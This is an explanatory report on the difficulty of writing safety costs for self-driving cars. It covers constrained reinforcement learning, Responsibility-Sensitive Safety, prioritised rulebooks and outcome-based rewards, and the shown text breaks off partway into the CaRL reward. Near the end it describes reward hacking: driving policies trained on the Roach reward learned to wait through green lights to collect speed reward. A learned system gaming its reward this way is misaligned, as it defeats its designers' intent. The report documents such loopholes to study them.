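# Why a complete safety cost for self-driving cars is hard to write: unsafe manoeuvres, other road users and the burden of evaluation

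## What a safety cost is and where the difficulty lies

A self-driving car has to decide several times a second how to steer and how hard to accelerate or brake. In many designs, a program does this by optimisation, scoring possible movements and choosing the one with the best score. The score has to include a safety cost, a number that measures how unsafe a piece of driving is, because a car that optimised only travel time would not stop for anyone. Writing a safety cost that covers everything a careful driver would avoid has proved hard, and researchers disagree about what to do instead.

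In this report, the ego vehicle is the self-driving vehicle whose behaviour is being judged. An actor is any other road user in the scene, such as a lorry, cyclist, pedestrian or dog.

### How an objective steers a car

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error. A state describes the scene at one moment, such as the positions and speeds of all the vehicles. An action is what the ego vehicle does next, such as a steering angle and an acceleration. A trajectory is a sequence of states and actions, which may last a few seconds or a whole trip. The policy is the rule that chooses an action in each state, and it is usually a neural network. After every action the program receives a reward, a number defined by its designers, and learning adjusts the policy to increase the expected sum of rewards. Later rewards usually count for slightly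 less, because a reward that arrives after t steps is multiplied by γ^t, where γ is a little below 1.

The reward is the only part of this procedure that refers to good driving. If the designers reward distance covered, the policy will learn to cover distance by whatever means the simulator permits. Li, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving*, list the ability to find ways of driving outside predefined rules as one of the method's attractions. The same freedom is a hazard when the objective has a gap, because a long enough search may well find it.

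A car can also optimise without learning by trial. A planner, the part of a driving system that picks the ego vehicle's next trajectory, may generate many candidates, score each one and execute the cheapest. Sadat, Ren and colleagues (2019), in *Jointly Learnable Behavior and Trajectory Planning for Self-Driving Vehicles*, describe a planner of this kind from Uber that looks ten seconds ahead. Its score is a weighted sum,

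f = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₙcₙ,

in which each c measures one aspect of the trajectory, such as closeness to obstacles or harsh braking, and each weight w sets how much that aspect matters.

An invented example shows how the weights affect the planner's choice. The ego vehicle comes up behind a cyclist. It can wait and lose 6 seconds, or pass at once with 1 metre of clearance where the designers want 1.5. The delay term is the number of seconds lost, with a weight of 1, and the clearance term is the square of the missing distance, here 0.25. With a clearance weight of 10, passing scores 2.5 and waiting scores 6, so the planner passes. With a weight of 30, passing scores 7.5, so the planner waits. The decision changes at a weight of 24, but nothing about cyclists or roads makes 24 the right threshold. Sadat and colleagues report that engineers spend a very significant part of their development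 time on this kind of retuning. They instead learned the weights from human driving but still wrote the terms by hand, so the learned weights could not account for a danger that no term measured.

### Why safety is split from reward

The simplest way to make a learning system careful is to subtract penalties from its reward. But a policy trained this way will still take a penalised action whenever the action gains more reward than the penalty subtracts.

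*Interactively Learning Preference Constraints in Linear Bandits* (Lindner, Tschiatschek and colleagues, 2022) compared penalties with constraints in Driver, a simple highway simulator. The car earned reward for holding a target speed. Rules such as keeping to a lane and keeping away from other cars were included either as a penalty on the reward or as a constraint, a limit that the chosen controller had to respect. When the researchers changed the scene so that three vehicles blocked the road, the penalised car tried to drive through the blockage to keep its speed up, while the constrained car stopped. When they changed the task to pulling over to the right, the old penalty was too strong and the car failed to do it. The penalty needed a new weight in each setting. Even the smallest weight that kept the car within the limit earned less reward than the constrained solution, which needed no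 tuning.

The formal version of this split is the constrained Markov decision process. A Markov decision process is a set of states, actions and rewards in which the chances of the next state depend only on the present state and action. The constrained version adds a cost c(s, a) for taking action a in state s, and a limit c_max. Write J_r(π) for the expected discounted sum of rewards under policy π, and J_c(π) for the expected discounted sum of costs. The problem is then to

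maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ c_max.

If c is 1 in an unsafe moment and 0 otherwise, J_c is roughly the number of unsafe moments to expect on a trip, and c_max is how many the designers will tolerate. That limit is easier to argue about than the weight of 24 in the cyclist case. Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024), in *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, add that keeping the cost separate from the reward lets designers reuse a cost function in a similar environment.

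The limit applies to an average, which matters if c_max is above zero. A policy that incurs a cost of 1 on every trip has the same J_c, before discounting, as one that incurs 100 on one trip in a hundred. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make a related criticism of most constrained methods in *Risk-Aware Decision-Making for Autonomous Overtaking*. These methods judge single actions or use expectations, so they can miss risk that builds up over a manoeuvre even when each step looks acceptable. Setting c_max to zero removes the averaging problem, provided that c is never negative, but then any false alarm in the cost violates the limit.

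Chirra and colleagues solve the constrained problem with PPO-Lagrangian. PPO, or proximal policy optimisation, is a learning algorithm that improves a policy in small, limited steps. It maximises reward and has no separate place for a cost. The Lagrangian version supplies one by adding a single number λ, never below zero, which acts as a price on cost, and by training the policy on r − λc in place of r. After each round of driving the program compares the measured cost with the limit and updates the price:

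λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_c − c_max)),

where η is a small step size. While the car is over the limit the price climbs, and once it is comfortably under the limit the price falls again. When training goes well, λ settles near the point where the policy just meets the limit. A penalty has therefore come back in, but with a weight that the training loop finds for itself on each new road.

These methods all take the safety cost c as given. They multiply the value c returns by λ, so if c returns 0 for a dangerous overtake, no value of λ will discourage it.

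### The difficulty as Chirra and colleagues state it

Chirra and colleagues say that the reward for driving is easy to write down but the safety cost is not. The reward can be based on the time taken to reach the destination. They call designing a cost that covers all unsafe behaviours "inherently complex" and give several separate reasons, so a remedy for one can leave the others unresolved.

The list of unsafe behaviours is open-ended. It includes aggressive lane changes and risky overtakes, neither of which a program can read directly from the state. Whether a lane change is aggressive depends on the gap, the speed of the car behind, whether that driver had warning, and how wet the road is. A designer can write a cost term for each of these factors but will then think of another, and no test can show that the list is complete.

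A cost must also take in every actor in the scene, including neighbouring vehicles and pedestrians, because a manoeuvre that is safe for most of them may still kill one. Designers commonly limit how many actors they consider. In the highway simulation of Liu and colleagues, the learning program receives the positions and speeds of at most the four nearest vehicles. That may be enough on a simulated motorway, but the nearest vehicles are not always the most dangerous. When a car pulls out, for example, a fast car some way back can be more dangerous than a slower one nearby.

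Evaluating a safety cost takes computation and, when a person has to watch the driving and judge it, human time. Measuring the distance to ten actors is trivial, but judging a manoeuvre requires predicting what those actors will do next. If each has three plausible futures, the scene as a whole has 3¹⁰, or 59,049. A planner can avoid this explosion by treating actors one at a time, but it then ignores how they affect each other. Chirra and colleagues warn that the computation needed to evaluate a full cost in a high-fidelity simulator can be prohibitive. Learning from human judgements can also require a great many of them. Lindner and colleagues gave their program the relevant features of Driver in advance, so it only had to learn how the features combined in a simple linear constraint. Their fastest method with a guarantee of correctness still needed about 100,000 yes-or-no judgements. Dropping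 the guarantee reduced the number to about 1,000.

Safety judgements are partly subjective, as Chirra and colleagues also say, so there may be no single correct cost to find. The evidence from Driver on this point is mixed. *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2018) reports a study in which ten people answered 150 queries, and their preferences in the driving task fell into two groups. Of the two people in the smaller group, one preferred a collision to leaving the road, and the other regarded some collisions as near misses, acceptable for the sake of keeping up speed. The paper nevertheless describes its users' preferences as very close to each other. Someone who prefers a collision to leaving the road in a simulation might also choose differently as a passenger in a real car. The study supports the fairly modest conclusion that most people agree about most simple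 driving, and a minority will disagree about cases that a designer would have thought beyond dispute.

Chirra and colleagues use the whole claim to motivate their method, which learns the cost from an evaluator's labels, but they do not test the claim. In their driving experiments, the evaluator was a script that generated its labels from a cost function they had already written by hand. That function fits in a short paragraph of an appendix and is a useful example of what goes wrong.

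### A hand-written cost at work

The Driver simulator shows a road from above. Each vehicle has a position, a heading and a speed between −1 and 1, and the ego vehicle can steer and accelerate. The only other actors are vehicles that follow fixed courses with a little random noise and do not react to the ego vehicle. The simulator already had scenes of a lane change and a blocked road, and Chirra and colleagues added an overtake on a two-lane road with oncoming traffic.

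Their reward gives 10 points for each unit of progress along the road. It takes away 1 point for leaving the road, driving backwards or straying from the lane centre, and 100 points for a collision, which also ends the episode. These values make some risk of a crash acceptable. Suppose an overtake gains one unit of road before time runs out, worth 10 points. If we ignore the later reward that a crash would lose, a policy that maximises the expected total should attempt the overtake whenever it adds less than a one-in-ten chance of a collision. Chirra and colleagues note that a reward with such penalties can still lead to unsafe behaviour, and give this as the reason for a separate cost.

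The cost is 1 whenever the ego vehicle leaves the road, drives backwards, exceeds the speed limit or comes too close to another vehicle. "Too close" has an exact meaning. With dx the sideways distance to the other vehicle and dy the distance along the road, the ego vehicle is too close if

exp(−b(c₁dx² + c₂dy²) + ba) ≥ 0.4,

where a = 0.01, b = 30, c₁ = 10 and c₂ = 2. Chirra and colleagues print the formula without the outer brackets, which leaves it unclear whether ba belongs in the exponent. Lindner and colleagues, who used the same term earlier, put it inside. Taking logarithms of both sides and dividing by b then gives

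10dx² + 2dy² ≤ 0.01 + 0.916/30 ≈ 0.0405.

This is an ellipse around the other vehicle, reaching √(0.0405/10) ≈ 0.064 units to each side and √(0.0405/2) ≈ 0.142 units ahead and behind. The constants are a matter of judgement. Lindner and colleagues used c₁ = 4 and c₂ = 1. With the same threshold of 0.4, those values would give an ellipse reaching about 0.101 units to each side and 0.201 units ahead and behind, roughly one and a half times as far in each direction.

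The formula does not include speed, so a gap of 0.15 units has a safety cost of zero whether the two cars are approaching each other slowly or quickly. Two situations with the cars in line (dx = 0) show how much this matters. Speeds are in units of distance per unit of time, so a car at speed 1 covers one unit of distance in one unit of time. In the first situation, the ego vehicle travels at 0.5 behind a car travelling at 0.4, and the gap closes at 0.1. In the second, the ego vehicle travels at 0.6, the speed limit in Lindner and colleagues' version, towards an oncoming car travelling at 0.4, and the gap closes at 1.0.

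| Gap along the road | Value of the formula | Cost | Time left, slower car ahead | Time left, oncoming car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | under 0.000001 | 0 | 5.0 | 0.50 |
| 0.30 | 0.006 | 0 | 3.0 | 0.30 |
| 0.20 | 0.12 | 0 | 2.0 | 0.20 |
| 0.15 | 0.35 | 0 | 1.5 | 0.15 |
| 0.14 | 0.42 | 1 | 1.4 | 0.14 |
| 0.10 | 0.74 | 1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |

The times run until the two positions coincide. Cars have length, so their bodies would touch sooner.

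Suppose the ego vehicle now overtakes a slower car by pulling into the opposite lane with an oncoming car in plain view. It stays under the speed limit and passes the slower car with slightly more than 0.064 units of side clearance. It then swerves back, and is 0.07 units to the side of the oncoming car's path when the gap between them is down to 0.15. The total cost is 0, the same as for this overtake on an empty road. If the ego vehicle had swerved a moment too late, the cost would have first risen above 0 only 0.14 time units before the collision. This is roughly like having a fixed ten-metre zone around each car on a real road. A driver gaining on the car ahead at 9 km/h takes four seconds to close ten metres, while two cars approaching each other at 90 km/h each take a fifth of a second.

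Summing the cost over time makes the problem worse. Cost accrues for every moment inside the ellipse, so a car that passes another at a closing speed of 1.0 accrues about a tenth of the cost of one that passes on the same line at 0.1. If c_max is zero, both passes break the limit, but under any looser limit the faster pass uses up less of it. The 100-point reward penalty for a crash, where the designers keep it, does not apply to a near miss.

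Changing the constants will not fix this. To give two time units of warning against the oncoming car, the ellipse would have to reach 2.0 units ahead, and then any car that followed another at less than that distance would count as unsafe, including every car in a slow queue. The obvious fix is to add a term for time to collision, the seconds until two road users would touch if both kept their present motion. This term catches the oncoming car, but it misses two cars travelling side by side at the same speed, a hand's breadth apart, because at constant speed they never touch. The ellipse is therefore still needed. Neither term detects the danger of overtaking just before the crest of a hill, where an unseen car may be coming the other way. Each fix is easy to write once someone has thought of the case it covers.

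Engineers have four main ways to address the difficulty. They can write formal driving rules ranked by priority, or penalise only outcomes such as collisions instead of listing manoeuvres. They can also learn the cost from driving that an evaluator, either a person or a program, has labelled safe or unsafe, or infer it from demonstrations of safe driving. The choice depends on whether written costs rank driving as people do, whether anyone can list every unsafe manoeuvre, which road users a cost must account for, what checking a cost requires, and whether a record of miles driven can replace that check.

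## The case for writing formal rules

Advocates of formal rules argue that nobody needs a complete list of unsafe manoeuvres. Tailgating, cutting in and overtaking into oncoming traffic look different, but each leaves somebody too little room to stop or move aside. A few general rules about distance and priority would therefore cover manoeuvres that no one has described in advance. They also argue that the most important rules should be hard limits, which the car may not cross whatever the reward.

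### Rare accidents and the size of the penalty

*Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2016) starts its argument for hard limits with a calculation about a car that learns to overtake. A trip without an accident earns a total reward between −1 and 1, depending on how well the car overtakes. A trip with an accident earns −r. If the chance of an accident is p, accidents lower the expected reward by pr.

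Suppose the designers will tolerate an accident probability p of one in a billion trips and set the accident penalty r at a million. A policy that crashed at a hundred times that rate would lose only 0.1 of expected reward to accidents, and it could earn that back by completing more overtakes. To rule this out, the designers need an r well above 1/p, which is a billion here.

A penalty of that size makes the reward very noisy. PPO and related methods drive a sample of trips and estimate from them which changes to the policy would raise the average reward. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove a lower bound on the variance of the reward R for one trip:

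Var(R) ≥ pr² − (pr + 1 − p)².

Accidents alone contribute pr² to the average squared reward, and the subtracted term is the largest possible value of the squared average. When r = 1/p, the lower bound on the variance is 1/p − (2 − p)², which is very close to 1/p when p is small. If p is one in a billion, the standard deviation is about 32,000, while the rewards for ordinary trips differ by at most 2. Averaging over a billion trips would still leave a standard error of 1.

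The lemma concerns the reward, but the estimated gradient, which gives the direction of improvement, has this reward as a factor, so it is noisy too. Subtracting a baseline from the reward usually reduces this noise, but it fails here because the program would have to estimate the baseline from the same rare accidents. The program would also need 1/p trips on average to encounter its first accident.

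The problem remains with a separate cost, as in constrained reinforcement learning. Training must still check that the accident rate is below p, which takes at least about 1/p trips, and the weight λ on the cost must rise to the order of 1/p before accidents outweigh the reward. Near misses are more common than accidents, so a cost for them would be much easier to learn from, but someone would have to define a near miss.

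Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues conclude that the safety limits belong outside the learned part of the system. In their design, the learned policy chooses "desires": a target speed, a position across the road and, for each other vehicle, whether to give way, go first or keep clear. A separate planner, which is not learned, turns these desires into a trajectory. The trajectory may not leave the road or come close to where the planner predicts another vehicle will be at about the same time. They tried the design on a double merge, where cars arrive from both sides and many must cross to the other side. They used proprietary software and call the trial a demonstration, not a reproducible experiment. They also did not specify how close to another vehicle the trajectory may come.

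### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

The same three researchers, who work at the driver-assistance company Mobileye, took up that question a year later. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, propose Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS. It is a mathematical version of the duty of care, the legal principle that people must take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. It consists of five rules:

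1. Do not hit the car in front.
2. Do not cut in recklessly.
3. Treat right of way as something others give you, not something you take.
4. Be careful where you cannot see far.
5. If you can avoid an accident without causing another, do so.

RSS is meant to ensure that the ego vehicle never causes a crash, and that no crash happens if everyone follows the rules. The ego vehicle can still be in a crash that others cause. For example, a car boxed in on a motorway can do nothing to stop the cars around it from driving into it.

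The first rule becomes a formula for the safe distance between two cars travelling in the same direction. The worst case is that the leader brakes hard and the follower, before reacting, is still speeding up. Let v_r and v_f be the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ the follower's response time, and a its greatest acceleration during that time. Let b_r be the braking that the follower is sure to achieve, and b_f the hardest braking that the leader might use. The safe distance is

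d = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)²/(2b_r) − v_f²/(2b_f),

or zero if this comes out negative. The first two terms are the distance that the follower covers before it brakes, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the leader's braking distance.

Two cars are travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h). The follower accelerates at 3 m/s² during its response time of 0.5 seconds, and the leader brakes at up to 8 m/s². If the follower is sure to brake at 4 m/s² or more, the minimum safe distance is 15 + 0.375 + 124.03 − 56.25, or about 83 metres. If it is sure to brake at 8 m/s² or more, the third term halves and the distance falls to about 21 metres. The table adds two other assumptions about the leader.

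| Follower's assured braking (m/s²) | Leader's hardest braking (m/s²) | Safe distance | Time gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 83 m | 2.8 s |
| 8 | 8 | 21 m | 0.7 s |
| 4 | 10 | 94 m | 3.1 s |
| 8 | 10 | 32 m | 1.1 s |
| 4 | no limit | 139 m | 4.6 s |
| 8 | no limit | 77 m | 2.6 s |

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues remark that motorway drivers often keep much less than 45 metres at this speed. If a car kept 83 metres in busy traffic, other drivers would move into the gap and the car would have to fall back each time.

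When the distance becomes unsafe, the follower must make what RSS calls the proper response. It may accelerate at no more than a during the response time and must then brake at b_r or harder until the distance is safe again. The proof that this prevents rear-end collisions is short. A collision can happen only after the distance has become unsafe. When the distance first becomes unsafe, the follower by definition still has room to stop in the assumed worst case. So it either regains a safe distance or stops without hitting the car ahead, and the same reasoning applies the next time the distance becomes unsafe. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) reports a machine-checked proof of this part of RSS in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine continuous motion with discrete decisions.

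For two cars that approach each other, the safe distance is the sum of their stopping distances. If both travel at 90 km/h and brake at 4 m/s², with the same response time and acceleration, it is about 201 metres. This distance grows with speed, unlike the fixed zone in the Driver simulator's cost.

### How a cut-in becomes a breach of distance

RSS uses a second safe distance, measured sideways, rather than a definition of an aggressive lane change. It counts a situation as dangerous only when the lengthways and sideways distances are unsafe at the same time. Cars side by side in neighbouring lanes are too close lengthways, but this is harmless while neither drifts towards the other. A car following another in the same lane is too close sideways, which is harmless while the gap ahead is long enough.

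The sideways distance is the room two cars need if each accelerates towards the other during the response time and then brakes until it stops moving sideways, plus a small margin. In an invented example, the ego vehicle, at 30 m/s, moves left into the path of a car 10 metres behind it doing 33 m/s. With both cars braking at 8 m/s² and the other values as before, the safe distance lengthways is 35 metres, so the 10-metre gap is already unsafe. If sideways acceleration is up to 0.5 m/s² and sideways braking is 1 m/s², the ego vehicle needs 1.44 metres of side clearance plus the margin when it drifts across at 1 m/s, and 0.69 metres plus the margin at 0.5 m/s.

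The situation becomes dangerous when the side clearance drops below that figure. Because the side clearance was the last distance to become unsafe, the proper response is for both cars to stop moving sideways towards each other. The car behind is holding its lane, so it already complies. The ego vehicle must stop drifting, and it is responsible if it continues and the cars collide. If it steered the same way 40 metres ahead of the other car, it would break no rule.

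The remaining rules use the same idea. A driver with a green light has priority but must still brake for a car stuck in the junction if there is enough room to do so. Where a building or the crest of a hill blocks the view, including when overtaking just before a crest, the ego vehicle must assume that another car may be coming at any speed up to a reasonable limit. If a pedestrian standing on a residential street has a response time of 0.5 seconds and accelerates and brakes at 2 m/s², the pedestrian's share of the safe distance is 50 centimetres.

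The checks also take little computation. The ego vehicle works out its proper response to each actor in the scene separately and obeys the strictest limit. With ten actors, it makes ten checks instead of predicting 59,049 joint futures. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues chose the definitions so that the separate limits cannot contradict each other. For example, the rules don't require a car to speed up when someone approaches fast from behind, because this could conflict with its duty to brake for the car ahead.

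### Where the assumed values come from

The proof fails if the leader brakes harder than b_f, and the follower cannot know what the leader's brakes can do. Human drivers face the same uncertainty and use experience to judge what to plan for. Few of them plan for every pedestrian on the pavement to leap into the road. The engineering association IEEE has tried to make such expectations explicit in a standard, IEEE 2846. Its overview of the standard (IEEE, 2022) defines behaviour as reasonably foreseeable if it is technically possible and has a credible or measurable rate of occurrence.

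For several common scenarios, the standard lists the quantities for which a safety model must assume a limit. When the car is behind another vehicle, the quantity is the maximum braking of the vehicle ahead. When the car is beside another road user, the quantities include sideways speed, sideways acceleration and response time. The standard gives these limits as symbols, and developers must find the numbers. The overview cites two regulatory precedents. German rules allow a car to assume that the vehicle ahead will brake at no more than 10 m/s². That assumption would lengthen the 83 metres above to 94. A United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping classes any braking by the system above 5 m/s² as an emergency manoeuvre.

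Measurements do not determine what pedestrian speed a car should assume. IEEE's review of 30 documents found an average speed of 1.5 m/s for pedestrians at one kind of crossing. For people running across a junction, it found maximum speeds of 4.6 m/s in one source and 12.4 m/s in others, which is about the top speed of a champion sprinter. A car that allowed for someone running out at 12.4 m/s from every kerb would make very little progress in a city.

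IEEE describes its scenarios as building blocks, not an exhaustive list. An amendment, published in May 2026 (IEEE, 2026), adds lane changes and more types of road user. A companion document, IEEE 3321, gives guidance on choosing and checking values. The working group excludes perception and prediction errors from the standard and says that compliance does not guarantee that the whole system is safe. The same limit applies to any proof about distances, because a car that fails to detect a cyclist cannot keep a safe distance from one.

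### Rulebooks and conflicts between rules

A driving system also needs rules about lanes, speed limits and comfort, and it cannot always obey all of them. If a car cannot stop for an obstacle and the only free path crosses a double solid line, it should cross the line. In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019), Censi, Slutsky and colleagues define a rulebook as a set of rules with an order of priority. They developed rulebooks for nuTonomy's cars.

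Each rule in a rulebook is a function that assigns every trajectory a number, which is zero for full compliance and higher for worse violations. A speed-limit rule might return the time spent above the limit. A rule against harming people might return the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so that slowing down still reduces the violation when the car cannot avoid a collision. One trajectory is at least as good as another if, for every rule it violates more severely, it does better on some rule of higher priority. A planner with a rulebook can therefore still choose when every option violates a rule, unlike a planner with only hard limits.

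The ranking uses no weights. In the earlier example of the cyclist, if clearance ranks above delay, a car that can pass only with too little room waits, whether for 6 seconds or 6 minutes. Such strict priority is desirable for collisions but can be excessive for clearance, because a shortfall of one centimetre outranks any delay.

Not every rule has to be ranked against every other. Censi and colleagues describe a lane with an obstacle in it and four possible trajectories. One stays stuck behind the obstacle, one squeezes past inside the lane, and two leave the lane, the second by a longer path. They rank getting past the obstacle highest and path length lowest, and put lane keeping and clearance in between without ranking those two against each other. Any trajectory that passes the obstacle is then better than staying behind it, and the shorter path outside the lane is better than the longer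 one. This leaves open whether to squeeze past or leave the lane, which a regulator or developer can settle by ranking lane keeping against clearance. Different countries could add their own priorities to a shared base in the same way. Developers can also learn details such as the minimum clearance from local driving, while keeping the rules against collisions at the top.

Censi and colleagues prove that a rulebook keeps all its strict preferences when designers add a priority between rules, merge rules of equal rank, or add a rule at the bottom. But a rule for a newly discovered danger usually belongs near the top, where this guarantee does not apply, so the designers must then recheck how the rulebook ranks trajectories.

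### Writing the rules in signal temporal logic

Chang, Beyazit and colleagues (2026) have made the most detailed attempt so far to write down and test such rules. In *ScenicRules*, they formalise 19 objectives, from avoiding collisions with pedestrians and cyclists to limiting jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. They believe the collection is the largest of its kind but call it "not exhaustive".

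Many of the rules use signal temporal logic, a notation for statements about quantities that change over time. The operator G, for "globally", means that a condition holds throughout an interval, and F, for "eventually", means that it holds at least once. "G (distance to the cyclist ≥ 1.5 m)" is a clearance rule, and "F (the car is in the target area)" is a progress rule. The notation also gives a measure, called robustness, of how far a rule is satisfied or violated. If the measured distances are 2.0, 1.7, 1.2 and 1.6 metres, the differences from 1.5 are 0.5, 0.2, −0.3 and 0.1. The robustness for G is the smallest difference, −0.3, which is negative because the rule is violated, while for F it would be the largest, 0.5.

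Chang and colleagues give each rule a violation score, which is higher for worse violations. They sometimes had to extend the standard measure. For leaving the road, they started with the area of the car outside the drivable surface. That area stops growing once the whole car is off the road, so they added the square of the car's distance from the drivable surface.

A clearance rule can score a trajectory by its largest shortfall or by the sum of its shortfalls. Suppose one trajectory comes 0.5 metres too close for a single time step, and another comes 0.2 metres too close for ten steps. The second is better by the maximum (0.2 against 0.5), but the first is better by the sum (0.5 against 2.0). *ScenicRules* uses the maximum by default, though the logic does not determine which measure is right.

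Chang and colleagues score a whole drive with one number. They give each rule the weight 2^m, where m is the number of rules with lower priority, and add up the weights of the violated rules. In their example, four rules have the weights 8, 4, 1 and 1. A drive that violates the top rule, against collisions, and one of the bottom rules, on clearance to the right, has an error value of 8 + 1 = 9. With these weights, violating one rule always adds more than violating all the lower-priority rules together. In the example, the top rule adds 8, while the other three add 6 in total. Weighted benchmark scores such as EPDMS do not guarantee this. However, the error value depends only on whether a drive violated each rule, so a light touch and a high-speed crash both add 8.

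Chang and colleagues then ran two fairly simple driving programs, one rule-based and one trained with PPO, through 200 common scenarios and 27 based on reports of real collisions. Between 77% and 99% of runs violated at least one rule, depending on the program and the type of scenario. A planner that treated all 19 objectives as hard limits would often find no permitted trajectory, so only a few of the highest-priority rules can be hard limits.

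### A test against human preferences

Formal rules are useful only if they rank driving roughly as people do. *The Reasonable Crowd* (Helou, Dusi and colleagues, 2021) provides the data for checking this. It covers 92 traffic scenarios, each with several trajectories, or ways of driving through it. Annotators compared two trajectories at a time and chose the one they preferred. For one pair, eight annotators chose the first trajectory and two chose the second. The Bradley–Terry statistical model converts such counts into a strength for each trajectory, which gives a consensus preference for each pair.

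Chang and colleagues compared this consensus with their rulebook, which ranks immediate safety first, followed by road compliance, safety-enhancing rules such as clearance, rules that make the car predictable to others, and precautionary measures. The rulebook agreed with the consensus on 80.9% of pairs. After training on the data, a random forest, which combines many decision trees, reached 82.3% and logistic regression reached 79.1%. The earlier rulebook of Helou and colleagues, combined with a decision tree, reached 78.4%. Each figure varied by about two or three percentage points between runs, so the differences are small. This is good evidence for writing formal rules, because Chang and colleagues designed their rulebook without the data and it did about as well as models trained on them. Tuning thresholds such as the minimum clearance raised agreement to 81.8%.

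The median annotator agreed with the consensus about 84% of the time, and Chang and colleagues attribute much of the rulebook's shortfall to this variation among people. That explanation is only partly convincing. Where the vote is nearly even, the consensus is partly chance. But people who disagree can still produce a clear majority on most pairs, and a good rulebook could match the majority more often than a typical individual does.

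A separate search chose an order of priority for each scenario. Agreement rose to 85.1% when the search could swap only neighbouring groups of rules, and to 86.0% when it could swap any two groups. Trying every possible order did not raise agreement above 86.0%. The search fitted each order to the same preferences used to score it, so these figures measure how well a rulebook can describe people's choices, not how well it would predict new ones.

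Chang and colleagues also rewrote individual rules and repeated the comparison on the whole dataset.

| Version of the rules | Agreement with people | Preferences that changed | Pairs where a different rule decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80.97% | – | – |
| Clearance scored by the sum of shortfalls | 80.92% | 6 | 1 |
| Vehicles sorted into front, left and right by the ego vehicle's heading, not its future path | 81.63% | 23 | 251 |
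| Only the car's centre point, not its whole body, must be on the correct side of the road | 78.95% | 69 | 171 |

The choice between maximum and sum made little difference on these data. Checking only the centre point made more, presumably because a car can then straddle the middle of the road without breaking the rule. The change to heading reversed only 23 preferences but altered the deciding rule in 251 pairs. Supporters value rulebooks because they give a reason for each decision, but here the reason often depended on a technical detail that rarely changed the preference.

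The test left out progress and passenger comfort because the dataset did not support them. Chang and colleagues argue that including them would do no harm, since they rank lowest. But drivers constantly weigh a little safety against a little progress, as with the cyclist, and the 80.9% does not show whether people always want safety to come first.

### Assumed values and changing priorities

An opponent can object that the assumed values are arbitrary, as hand-set weights are. The same formula gave 83 metres or 21 metres, depending on one braking figure. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021), which translates RSS into a logic of obligations and permissions, says that the line between assertive and aggressive driving depends on what a particular society accepts.

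Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept that the values involve a choice and argue that regulators should make it. Larger safety margins make the proof hold in more situations but slow traffic, and the right values may differ between robots and people or between dry roads and ice. This reply is strong for values that describe the ego vehicle, because engineers can measure its braking on a test track, whereas they cannot measure the correct weight for a cyclist's clearance. The reply is weaker for values that describe other people's behaviour. Data can show how often drivers brake harder than 8 m/s², but someone still has to decide how rare such braking must be before a car may ignore it.

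Priorities are harder to specify because they change with the situation. An ambulance on duty may drive against the traffic, and a car with weak brakes should put keeping its distance first. Chang and colleagues found a less obvious case in the Reasonable Crowd data, where several pedestrians walk close to the ego vehicle. Their default rulebook favoured swerving or changing lanes to restore clearance, but most annotators wanted the car to hold its course because the pedestrians themselves had come too close.

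Chang and colleagues respond by arranging the rules in groups, so that a designer can reorder a few groups instead of choosing among more than 10³⁵ possible orders of 19 rules. A program can also find a suitable order from labelled examples, though they say that learning preferences accurately remains difficult. Either way, someone must list the possible situations in advance, and the car must recognise which one it is in. Chang and colleagues also suggest distinguishing violations that the ego vehicle causes from those that others cause, as RSS does when it assigns responsibility. That would handle the pedestrians with a general principle instead of a special case, but they have not yet tested it.

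## The case for penalising outcomes and not manoeuvres

Chang and colleagues needed 19 rules to describe good driving, and people's preferred order of priority among them changed from scene to scene. Other designers would specify almost none of this. They reward the car for reaching its destination, penalise the few outcomes that must not happen, such as a collision, and let the policy learn in training which manoeuvres end badly. Nobody then has to define a reckless cut-in, because if cutting in leads to crashes during training, the policy receives less reward for it and learns to do it less often.

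In the standard textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, Russell and Norvig recommend judging a program by what its designers want to achieve in the world, not by how they think it should behave. A robot vacuum cleaner rewarded for the dirt it picks up can get more reward by dumping the dirt and collecting it again. Sutton and Barto give the same general advice in another standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning*, using chess as their example. A program should be rewarded for winning, because one rewarded for taking pieces may take them and lose the game.

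### Waiting at a green light

Most designers of learned driving systems have departed from this advice because a reward for results alone gives an untrained system little help in working out which of its many actions were good. They often use a shaped reward, which also gives credit for behaviour thought to help, such as staying near the lane centre. Roach, a popular planner for the CARLA driving simulator, learned from a reward of this kind. At every step, hand-written rules compute a desired speed, position and heading, and the reward is higher the closer the car comes to them.

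*CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) reports a loophole in the Roach reward, a behaviour that scores well but that the reward's designers did not want. At a red light the desired speed is zero, so a stationary car collects the full speed reward at every step. Traffic lights in CARLA stay red for a long time and green only briefly. Some policies learned to stay stopped through the green light and wait for the next red one.

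A program learning to drive can score more by never moving than by setting off and crashing. Suppose a light is red for 30 seconds and green for 5, the program acts ten times a second, and matching the desired speed earns 1 point per step. The desired speed at a red light is zero, so a car that never moves earns at least 300 points in every 35-second cycle. A beginner that sets off at the green light and crashes 20 seconds later earns at most 200 points in total.

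In many training runs, the policy eventually lost the habit, but traces of it remained. Under one fully trained policy, the car slowed from 4 to 3 m/s as it approached a green light and sped up again after passing it. Jaeger and colleagues presume that it was trying to catch the next red. Knox, Allievi and colleagues found flaws in nearly all the published driving rewards they audited, so Roach is not an isolated case.

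### The CaRL reward step by step

Jaeger and colleagues propose a reward with only one source of income, progress along the route. At step t it is

r_t = RC_t × (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ) − T.

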